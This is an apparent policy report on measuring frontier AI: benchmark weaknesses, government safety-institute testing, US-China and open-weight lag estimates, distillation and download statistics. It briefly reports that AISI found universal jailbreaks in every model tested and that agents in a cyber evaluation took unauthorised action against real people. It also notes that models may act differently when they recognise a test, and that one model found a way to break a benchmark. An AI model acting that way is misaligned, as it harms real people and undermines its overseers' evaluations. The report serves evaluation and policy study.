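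Models could have learned the solutions to SWE-bench Verified problems in training, because the software projects and their fixes are public. OpenAI found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI's audit looked at problems that models failed, so it would have missed tests that are too lenient. Epoch AI now also reviews benchmarks and has rated SWE-bench Verified "Flawed".

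Keeping problems secret protects a benchmark from this, but it also keeps outsiders from finding mistakes in them. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems, after governments and companies had quoted scores on the earlier version for more than a year. The hardest part saturated soon afterwards. Its top score was about 5% at its launch in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra reached about 98% on the corrected problems in September 2026.

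Even a sound benchmark gives different results depending on how testers run it. In Epoch AI's experiments, summarised in The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, one model scored from 74% to 80% on GPQA Diamond depending on the settings. On SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps) moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, by up to 15. On a benchmark with a slope like that of WeirdML or ARC-AGI, a 15-point difference would correspond to roughly three to seven ECI points, or three to six months of progress at the recent rate, if that benchmark were the only evidence.

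The differences were largest between the companies that host open-weight models for customers. GLM-4.6, another Chinese model, scored around 80% on GPQA Diamond through some hosts and below 40% through others, because some hosts cut answers short or passed on settings incorrectly. An official who sees a low score for an open-weight model should find out who ran it before concluding that the model is weak.

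Capable models also find faults in benchmarks that the designers missed. Stewart reports that GPT-6 Astra found a way to break Epoch AI's board game benchmark. Designers respond by setting harder tasks and keeping some problems private. Artificial Analysis raised the share of hidden tests in its index from 20% to 45% over the same three versions in which Astra and Fable 5.1 drew level.

### The OECD's levels

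The OECD's AI Capability Indicators, first published in June 2025, describe five levels of ability in each of nine areas, including language, problem solving, social interaction, vision and the handling of objects. The fifth level corresponds to full human ability. Experts in computer science and psychology wrote the descriptions, then placed the systems of late 2024 at level two or three in every area, using benchmark results where good ones existed and their own judgment elsewhere.

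A ministry of labour or education will often find the indicators more useful than an index, because it can compare a written description of a level with what a job or a school subject requires. An ECI score of 174 does not show whether a model could do a receptionist's work. The indicators also cover abilities such as handling objects, while Epoch AI has separate scores only for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity.

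The OECD's scale has only five levels, so AI abilities can change a great deal before a rating does, and the ratings have no error margin to show how far the experts disagreed. The ratings from late 2024 are also out of date, as the highest ECI score has since risen 31 points from about 143. The indicators avoid one of the main faults of benchmarks because developers can't train a model directly on an expert's opinion, though an impressive demonstration may still sway an expert. Officials could use the OECD's levels to decide which abilities matter for a policy and newer test results to judge how fast those abilities are changing.

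### Past forecasts and what happened

METR published its seven-month doubling time before the models that test it existed, so it can serve as a forecast. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50 minutes in February 2025, it implied a horizon of about two hours and 35 minutes by February 2026. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, starts at five hours, so the original trend was too slow even after allowing for noise.

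Forecasts of the ECI have done better. In the spring of 2026, bettors on Manifold's prediction market *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* thought the top score was most likely to fall between 170 and 175. They gave that range a 29% chance, with 38% for a lower score and 33% for a higher one. Fable 5.2 scored 174, within that range. Extending Epoch AI's trend from GPT-5.5 Pro's score of about 162 in April would have given 169 by the day Fable 5.2 came out, five points too low. Stewart cautions that Fable's one score can't establish that progress has sped up again.

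The year's top score could still change. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), and a score about a point above Fable's would bring the record to the edge of the next range. The November revision also changed the average score by about a point.

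## What safety institutes learn by testing models themselves

Researchers outside government usually test the released version of an AI model, which has safeguards that may make it refuse requests the underlying model could carry out. Government safety institutes can often start testing before release, and developers sometimes switch off safeguards for them. Officials can therefore learn more about a model's dangers from these tests than from a capability index, but the public sees only some of the results.

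The British and American institutes have different jobs. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the institute's mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It must also assess foreign models and the state of international competition, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

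### What government testers can see

In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI access to their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch* reports that developers frequently supply versions with reduced or missing safeguards, and that experts from other agencies can join the tests.

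Some safeguards may stay on even in these tests. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests and can also run separate programs that screen requests and answers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that CAISI tested the American models' abilities without the screening programs but with the trained refusals in place. If those models refused some tasks, their scores may understate their abilities.

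Governments can also write tests that draw on secret information. In June 2026, President Trump ordered several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities, according to a legal summary on Mondaq.

AISI accesses closed models through an API, which lets its software send requests to the developer's servers, and often can't fine-tune them. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own servers. In some ways, CAISI can therefore examine Chinese open-weight models more freely than American closed ones.

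### From a threat to a result

An evaluation starts with a question about a threat, such as whether a chatbot could help someone without scientific training work with viruses. Testers then need tasks that resemble the threat and can be scored. AISI asked models to write protocols, or step-by-step instructions for an experiment. An automated judge scored each protocol from 1 to 10, where a score below 5 meant the protocol lacked an essential component. AISI checked this scale by trying selected protocols in a laboratory.

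AISI tested whether a model helps people by comparing non-experts who used one with a group that had only the internet. The model users had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. If 10% of the internet-only group had succeeded, about 34% of the model users would have. Writing a protocol is easier than carrying it out, though AISI says novices with a model's help have also succeeded at hard laboratory tasks.

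Testers also have to work to draw out what a model can do. In one experiment, AISI spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions it gave a model for cyber tasks. The model's success rate rose by nearly ten percentage points, and it reached a 25% success rate with only about 13% as many tokens. A tester with less time would have underestimated the model. Test results are therefore better evidence that a model has a dangerous ability than that it lacks one.

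AISI staff test safeguards by looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to answer many kinds of forbidden request. They have found one in every system they have tested. For two models released six months apart, the time an expert needed to break the safeguards against biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours. This is encouraging, but the comparison covers only two models and one of the best-defended subjects.

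### AISI's trend figures

UK AISI published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, after testing more than 30 models in two years. Until then, it had shared its results mainly with government and AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

| Tasks | Earlier success rate | Later success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks for people with one to three years' experience | Under 9% (late 2023) | 50% (2025) |
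| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% (late 2023) | Over 40% (mid-2025) |
| Simplified steps of self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers | Under 5% (early 2023) | Over 60% (summer 2025) |

In biology and chemistry, AISI compares models with experts with doctorates or equivalent experience. Experts scored 44% on questions about what had gone wrong in a biology experiment, and the best models scored almost 90% higher, which would be about 83%. AISI warns that success in controlled tests may not carry over to the real world. The self-replication figures cover only 11 of its 20 tasks, all simpler than the real actions. The report also doesn't name the models, so outsiders can't compare its results with their own.

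AISI also estimates how quickly the time horizon for cyber tasks is growing. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon doubled every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened this to 4.7 months, according to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The horizon would grow 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes at an 80% success rate, so a year of growth would bring it to 45 minutes at the first rate or 94 minutes at the second.

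This difference probably comes partly from the periods covered, as with METR's estimates. The 4.7-month estimate covers progress since reasoning models appeared in late 2024, while the chart in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* goes back to early 2023. AISI had also called the eight-month estimate an upper bound.

The tasks are self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of them and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that results stay comparable over time. This is low compared with the up to 100 million tokens AISI allows in its larger simulations, but without a limit the best models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon.

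Even with the limit, the newest models are close to the maximum the tests can measure. Only six tasks take people eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five. Both models exceeded the 4.7-month trend, but the tests are too easy to show by how much. The 4.7-month estimate is more robust, because leaving out any one earlier model gives a result between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI calculates a similar 4.2 months from METR's software tasks, which supports the estimate, although AISI borrowed the method from METR.

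### An attack on a simulated company

AISI also tests whether a model can carry out a whole attack. One test, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, so it doesn't have to break in.

A later version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models with confidence. A model with a 45% chance of success on each attempt would succeed six or more times in about a quarter of ten-attempt tests, and three or fewer times in about another quarter. The average number of steps completed is more informative because it also counts partial progress.

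The simulated network has no defenders, and the model isn't penalised for triggering alarms. Success therefore suggests that a model could attack a small, badly protected company, but it is weak evidence that the model could attack a well-defended one. Tests like these can also go wrong. UK AISI has disclosed that agents in a routine cyber evaluation took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

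### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI's first major comparison of American and Chinese models, in September 2025, covered three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025.

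In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and concluded that it was about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI's method resembles Epoch AI's, but it leaves out the slope and calculates a difficulty for each task instead of each benchmark. It then converts the results to a scale on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds. On tasks that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

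The gap varied greatly between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Are the tasks public? | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Yes | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | Yes | 81% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | Yes | 71% | 32% (estimated from a sample) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | No, but a few outsiders may have seen them | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench (software) | No | 78% | 44% |

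CAISI contrasts these results with DeepSeek's own, which made V4 look about as good as American models released two months earlier. DeepSeek could not have trained V4 on CAISI's two unpublished benchmarks, but that doesn't fully explain the gap between V4 and American models, which is just as wide on the public cyber benchmark. Leading models already score near the maximum on GPQA Diamond, so it couldn't have shown a large difference.

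The eight-month figure depends more on CAISI's choice of benchmarks than on chance. V4's score has a margin of error of 28 points. If GPT-5, released eight months before GPT-5.5, scored about the same as V4, the American frontier gained roughly 460 points in that time, and 28 points would be about two weeks of progress. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it could not have picked the ones that made V4 look worst. DeepSeek was more modest than CAISI's contrast suggests, since its technical paper put V4 three to six months behind the frontier, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

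CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 shows how test conditions can favour one side. CAISI removed the American models' screening programs when it measured ability and restored them when it measured safety. Both decisions make sense, since ability tests show what a model can do and safety tests show what the public can get from it. But CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights, so the safety test compared American models with their screening programs to GLM-5.2 without any protection that Z.ai may add to its own service. The safety results are therefore more relevant to someone who plans to download GLM-5.2 than to a customer of Z.ai.

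UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, a week after the model came out and before the planned release of its weights. In tests on 41 known weaknesses in the Chrome browser's software, K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, which is the most serious outcome. The strongest American models did so on 20 of the 41 on average. In "The Last Ones", K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

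The hosting arrangements limited which tests the institutes could run, and K3's overall cyber score comes from the Chrome benchmark alone. Small differences on that benchmark may not mean much, since CAISI's July assessment scored GLM-5.2 at 21% and the joint assessment scored it at 24%. The gap between K3 and the American models is much too large to be explained by this kind of variation. But K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, while the released versions of the American models have protections that the testers had switched off, so the practical difference for an ordinary criminal may be smaller than the scores suggest. UK AISI has separately estimated that a recent open-weight model was four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber ability.

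### Voluntary review before release

The executive order of June 2026 gave the US government another way to examine models early. Developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models qualify.

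Officials finished the detailed framework by the beginning of August but kept it secret. According to sources cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and it doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art". Leaving out open-weight models is a serious gap, because developers can't recall the weights once people have downloaded them. CAISI can still test open-weight models, but often only after release.

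By September the White House had not published the framework. Neither the government nor the companies have to release results or say who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had submitted GPT-6 Astra, and he called the process "productive."

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that companies don't know which agency judges them or what standard they have to meet, and that they can't appeal. It also questions how voluntary the arrangement is, since a senior official has said that the government would probably impose export controls on a company that doesn't cooperate. Such a threat might persuade more companies to submit their models, but it gives them little reason to voluntarily report problems.

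### Dependence on companies and politicians

A test before release covers only the version the developer supplied. A later version of Mythos Preview did better in AISI's tests than the earlier one, and only the later version completed both simulated attacks. Thirty days is little time for the kind of preparation that raised a model's cyber score in AISI's two-week experiment. CAISI also has no permanent basis in law, and its agreements with developers are voluntary.

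CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, including some of unreleased models, but it has described few of them publicly. Its detailed reports on DeepSeek, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 include scores for American models, which makes them a rare public source on what those models can do without screening programs. Readers can't tell whether any of the unpublished assessments found a serious problem in an American model.

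Politics has affected CAISI more visibly than AISI. CAISI director Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost the job after four days. The Washington Post reported that White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it was clear that "American AI dominates". His department also promotes American technology, so it has an interest in how the comparison turns out.

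CAISI's later reports include findings that don't fit that message. It concluded that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks, and that GLM-5.2 probably resisted hijacking attempts better than other open-weight models. Political pressure is therefore more likely to affect which models CAISI tests and which results it publishes than the scores themselves. Models can also sometimes tell a test from real use and may behave differently in each, which would be a problem even for an independent institute.

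Institutes in other countries could repeat some tests, which could expose errors or bias. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, met in Seoul in July 2026 to work on common methods. According to NIST, the network has published key practices and open questions for measuring AI. Common methods would make results easier to compare. For example, CAISI's scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', probably because CAISI uses different instructions, tools and token limits.

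CAISI runs many of its tests on Inspect, a platform that AISI developed and made public. Sharing it saves work and removes accidental differences between the institutes' tests, but a fault in the platform could affect both institutes' results. To check the first institute's results independently, a second institute would need to write its own tasks and have access to the same unreleased model, which only the developer can grant.

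## How far one country or group of models is behind another

Lag is the time a follower takes to match a score that a leader has already reached. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. Estimates published in 2026 for Chinese or open-weight models range from about three to nine months. Researchers disagree about what counts as a match, and that choice can change the estimate by several months even with the same scores.

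### Counting the months

To calculate the lag on a given day, researchers take the follower's best score so far and look up when the leader first exceeded it:

lag = today's date − date on which the leader first exceeded the follower's best score

scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls this the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current score. It is a forecast, so it depends on assumptions about the follower's future chips and researchers.

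Scores that Epoch AI published before it revised its capabilities index (the ECI) in November 2026 are enough for an example:

| Model | Country | Release | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | United States | 7 August 2025 | 150.00 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | United States | 18 November 2025 | 153.45 |
| GLM-5.1 | China | 7 April 2026 | 149.94 |
| Kimi K2.6 | China | 20 April 2026 | 151.60 |

Gemini 3 Pro was the first American model to score above Kimi K2.6's 151.60, so K2.6 was five months behind when it came out. GLM-5.1, released two weeks earlier, scored 0.06 points less than GPT-5, which puts it eight months behind by the formula. That difference is meaningless because GLM-5.1's interval runs from about 148 to 157, so the eight-month figure is an artifact of the formula. If scores within one point count as equal, GLM-5.1 matched GPT-5 and the first American model ahead of it was Gemini 3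 Pro, which makes the lag about four and a half months.

Epoch AI uses the one-point rule to compare countries. It found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months. The longest gap ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed the original GPT-4.

Epoch AI used a more lenient rule to compare open-weight models with closed ones. It randomly resampled its benchmark results many times, recalculated every score, and treated an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the closed model in at least 5% of the samples. An open-weight model can therefore count as level with a closed model that is probably better. Under this rule, open-weight models were four months behind, averaged over every day from January to late May 2026. The lag would have been six months if the open-weight model's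 actual score had to be higher than the closed model's.

The gap in points also suggests that open-weight models were more than four months behind. They trailed by 8 points on average, or about seven months of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year. Epoch AI compares the 8 points to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Six months is therefore a better single figure for that period than four.

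A group of models can also be only a few months behind and still be much less capable, because ability jumps when new models come out. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, calculated that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 on Artificial Analysis's index 3.4 months after GPT-5.4 came out. By then, Claude Fable 5 was nine points ahead of both.

### Other tests, private models and price

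The lag in one skill may differ from the lag in general ability. UK AISI's estimate of four to seven months covers only cyber tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months for cyber ability in October 2026, based on GLM-5.3, and about seven months on a test that uses photographs of IKEA furniture assembly.

Open-weight models tend to look closer to closed models on public benchmarks than on private ones. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post by the team behind the WeirdML benchmark, found that the gap was almost twice as large on private benchmarks. Part of the difference may come from tuning models to public tests. Another part may come from faulty hosting, because people with private questions often use outside companies to run Chinese models, and those companies may run them incorrectly. Doubling Epoch AI's four-month estimate gives eight months,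 the same as CAISI's figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro, although CAISI used a mixture of public and private tests.

Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, used METR's time horizons instead and estimated that open-weight models were 4.4 months behind closed ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. It calculated that the horizon doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up within about 11 months. But METR's own estimate of the doubling time since 2023 is about 4.3 months, and its tasks are too short to measure the strongest closed models, so Mozilla has probably underestimated how fast those models are improving. Mozilla also advocates open models, and its chief technology officer described the report as partly advocacy.

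All these estimates date a model from its public release. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that this understates the American lead, because Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly. The writer therefore adds two months to the lag, by personal estimate. Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec points out in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* that China has unpublished models too, and that the true gap could be smaller or larger than it looks. ChinaTalk's correction is probably in the right direction, but nobody outside the companies can check its size.

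Comparing models at equal cost can remove the lag or lengthen it. Mozilla reported that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, scored about four points below Claude Opus 4.8 on a test of command-line work, at less than a fifth of the cost per test. For the same money, a buyer could run GLM-5.2 five times on each task and, if the results are easy to check, keep the best one. GLM-5.2 might then do better than Claude Opus 4.8. The gap is wider for someone who wants to run a model on their own hardware. On Artificial Analysis's index, the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top model, and the best that fits on a single GPU scored 23 below. Kimi K3 is far too big for either, since Mozilla's recommended setup has at least 64 chips.

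### Half a year, or 2.7%

80,000 Hours, a careers advice nonprofit, says that across dozens of tests the best Chinese models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier. This seems to contradict the 2026 Stanford AI Index, which found that the top American model led by only 2.7% in March 2026, as quoted in Wilkins's *China Is Starting to Pull Ahead of US in AI Race*.

| Source | Who is behind | Measured on | Gap |
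|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models | ECI, early 2026 | 4 months (6 with a stricter rule) |
| Epoch AI | Chinese models | ECI, 2023–2025 | 7 months |
| UK AISI | Open-weight models | Cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| 80,000 Hours | Chinese models | Dozens of tests | 6.5 months |
| Stanford AI Index | Chinese models | Human votes, March 2026 | 2.7% |

The 2.7% refers to scores on Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. As with CAISI's scale, a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of winning. If the leading model has 1,500 points, a 2.7% lead is about 40 points, and the leader would win about 56% of the votes between the two. The percentage means little by itself because the scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would shrink the percentage lead to 1.6% without changing the voters'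 choices.

A model that wins 56% of Arena votes against another can be half a year ahead of it. That share corresponds to a lead of about 40 points, which would be six months of progress if the top Arena score rose by 80 points a year. Both models answer many everyday questions well, so voters choose on tone or length, and a model that is much better at hard tasks gains few extra votes. The difference can matter a great deal on difficult work, as it did when CAISI gave DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 its unpublished software tasks.

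### How much of the lag is chips, and how much is copying

ChinaTalk summarises an analysis by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, that tries to explain why China isn't further behind. The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Judging by how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, this should put the American laboratories about 13 months ahead. IFP estimates that Chinese laboratories recover about 6.5 of those months by distilling American models, which leaves a gap close to the measured lag.

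80,000 Hours compares the effect of distillation to having four times as many chips. This follows if every doubling of compute is worth the same amount of time. Sixteen times the compute is four doublings and is worth 13 months, so each doubling is worth 3.25 months. The 6.5 months gained from distillation then equals two doublings, or four times the compute.

The ratio of 16 is hard to verify. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, but China's largest technology companies have far more chips than either. ChinaTalk estimates China's total compute at 1.8 to 4.8 million H100-equivalents, and that range alone would move the predicted lead by about four and a half months.

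Converting a compute advantage into months of lead seems reasonable, at least for the past few years. Training compute has grown fivefold a year and better algorithms have doubled its effect every nine months, so effective compute has grown about 12.6-fold a year. At that rate, a 16-fold advantage is worth about 13 months. If the largest training runs are now growing only 2.5-fold a year, the same advantage would be worth about 18 months. The calculation also assumes that Chinese laboratories learn of better algorithms as soon as American ones do.

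The share that IFP attributes to distillation has the weakest support. IFP calibrated it partly on experiments that DeepSeek ran with its R1 model. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes a small DeepSeek model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after training on 800,000 examples from the company's strongest model. A Chinese model already near the frontier may gain much less from Claude or GPT than a weak model gains from a strong one.

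Beren (2026, *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*) accepts that synthetic data from frontier models gives a new model a good start in reasoning, but denies that distillation is the main driver of Chinese progress. ChinaTalk argues that China gains more than 6.5 months from following the United States, because Chinese laboratories can do more than copy outputs. They can also buy specialised training data cheaply a few months after American laboratories paid full price, or adopt methods that others have already proven. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, quoted by Hindustan Times, estimates that the lag could almost double without distillation. This agrees with IFP's estimate, but it's unclear how independent the two are.

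The scale of copying is at least partly documented. Anthropic reported that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Anthropic has a reason to stress the problem, because it wants Congress to outlaw industrial-scale distillation. The number of messages also doesn't show how much they improved the firms' models.

A better test may be under way. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. If IFP is right, the lag should grow towards 13 months as Chinese laboratories release models trained without that data. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate that it could reach nine months. However, the US government restricted access to rented chips at about the same time, and Zhipu AI has reportedly delayed releases for lack of them, so if the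 lag does grow, it will be hard to tell which measure caused it. Distillers may also still get useful data, since ChinaTalk notes that a customer can see the code a model writes and the actions it takes even when its reasoning is hidden.

### What a lead permits

In an essay that Qian quotes, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as the American lead allows. If they slow by more, he writes, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. He therefore wants to keep the lead "as large as possible". Anthropic would benefit commercially from the export controls and distillation rules that this position implies.

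IFP's analysis suggests that a seven-month lead might let American companies pause for more than seven months before China caught up. Chinese laboratories could keep learning from the models already released, but once they had matched those they would have to advance with their own, much smaller, stock of chips. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a Chinese press report that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, barred his company's AI division from distilling other firms' models, partly because copying Claude could close the gap but was unlikely to put ByteDance ahead. ChinaTalk concludes that a slowdown would reduce the United States' lead by less than many people think. For example, if American companies held back each new model for six extra months, Chinese ones would lose about six months of new material to copy.

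This conclusion depends on how much of Chinese progress comes from distillation, which is disputed. If Beren is right that distillation matters little, Chinese progress would continue at nearly the same speed during an American pause, and Amodei's limit would apply almost as he states it.

Qian doubts that any measured lead would settle the matter. She asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Benchmarks have consistently shown Chinese models behind, but Qian argues that people still believe China is catching up because of its other supposed advantages. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian says that industry uses most of it and that China lacks the advanced chips to turn more power into useful computing.

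Statements by David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, support Qian. He put the lead at three to six months in Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development*, and at six to nine months in a remark quoted by 80,000 Hours. Even with this longer estimate he treated the race as urgent, adding that "every month counts". Amodei's argument has the same weakness in practice, because someone who wants the largest possible lead never has to say when it is large enough.

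How long a lead needs to be also depends on its purpose. The Cipher Brief argues that a lead of a few months means almost nothing to armed forces, which take years to absorb new technology. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* suggests that China is more likely to cooperate on AI safety if the United States is comfortably ahead, though whether a lead is comfortable depends as much on perception as on its length. In computer security, if UK AISI's estimate of the lag holds, defenders have four to seven months to fix the weaknesses that a new closed model can find before anyone can download a model that finds them too.

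## How open-weight models spread: counting releases, downloads and derived models

Anyone can run an open-weight model without telling its developer, so outsiders judge how far these models have spread mainly from the records of model hubs. Hugging Face, the main hub, hosts more than 3 million models and has more than 18 million users, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026). Each model has a repository, which is a page showing its files, its download count and whatever the uploader has entered about its licence and origins.

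The number of models on the hub is a poor measure of their use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki et al., 2025) found that fewer than half of the 1.88 million public models had at least 200 downloads, and that those models accounted for 97.6% of all downloads. Developers also publish the same model in many sizes and formats. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counts 66 models in Qwen3, one generation of the Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

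### What counts as one download

Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the hub measures downloads by counting requests for a few chosen files, usually config.json, a short text file that describes the model's design. Counting every file would inflate the total, because a large model consists of many files. Every request for a chosen file counts, even a HEAD request, which returns information about the file without the file itself. A program's check that its stored copy is up to date can therefore be counted as a download.

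Hugging Face counts dataset downloads more strictly than model downloads. According to its *Datasets Download Stats*, everything that one network address fetches within five minutes counts as a single download. Models have no such limit, so a researcher who reloads a model twenty times in an afternoon can add twenty downloads.

The same rule can also miss real downloads. A reply in the forum thread *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing zero?* explains that the count may stay at zero if a repository has no config.json or a program fetches only the weights. Downloads can be overcounted for GGUF, a file format popular for running models on personal computers. Every GGUF file counts, and a repository may hold the same model at several levels of compression, so copying the whole repository adds several downloads.

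Publishers can raise their own Hugging Face download counts. Software Mansion documents a function, *triggerHuggingFaceDownloadCounter()*, that raises the count when an app fetches a file from the company's own repositories. The function is probably meant to record real downloads that the standard rule would miss, but the same kind of request would raise the count even if nothing were downloaded.

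Even the all-time download count can fall from one day to the next, as users noticed for several models in another forum thread, *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*. Outsiders can't tell from the public figures whether this was a fault or a correction.

### One download for millions of users

Much of the traffic on the hub comes from automated software tests. Programmers often set these up to download a model and check their code after every change. Longpre and colleagues give the example of vLLM, a program for running language models, whose tests download OPT-125M, a small model that hardly anyone uses for anything else.

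If such tests fetch a small model a million times, while a company downloads DeepSeek-V3 once and sells access to it to a million customers, the hub records a million downloads for the small model and one for DeepSeek-V3. Lambert and Brand acknowledge that a large deployment can count as a single download, and that cloud companies may keep their own copies of popular models. The hub's count also misses downloads from mirrors, which are sites that host copies of its files, and from rival hubs such as China's ModelScope.

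Small models dominate download counts. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track. Longpre and colleagues, who include image and speech models, found that the median model downloaded in 2025 had 406 million parameters, while DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion. A government worried about misuse of the most capable open-weight models can learn very little from total downloads, because most are of small models.

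Compressed copies change who gets credit for downloads. Volunteers and software makers reduce the precision of a model's parameters so that it fits on a smaller computer, then upload the result under their own names. Three such groups (lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community) received over 22% of the downloads of models less than a year old in the period to August 2025. When someone downloads a compressed Qwen model from one of them, Alibaba's count doesn't change.

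### The shift from American to Chinese models

Longpre and colleagues had the best data for removing these distortions. Four of them work at Hugging Face, and they used its internal logs of weekly downloads from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted each user at most once a day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads, which left 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models. Because old software keeps loading old models automatically, they also counted a download only if the model was less than a year old.

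By this measure, Chinese developers overtook American ones for the first time in the year to August 2025, with 17.1% of downloads against 15.8%. The lead is small compared with the almost 58% of downloads that went to models from unaffiliated individuals or online communities, which the study assigns to no country. Many of those models are adaptations of American or Chinese ones. When Longpre and colleagues credited each adaptation to the developer of the original model, China still gained while the United States lost its earlier dominance.

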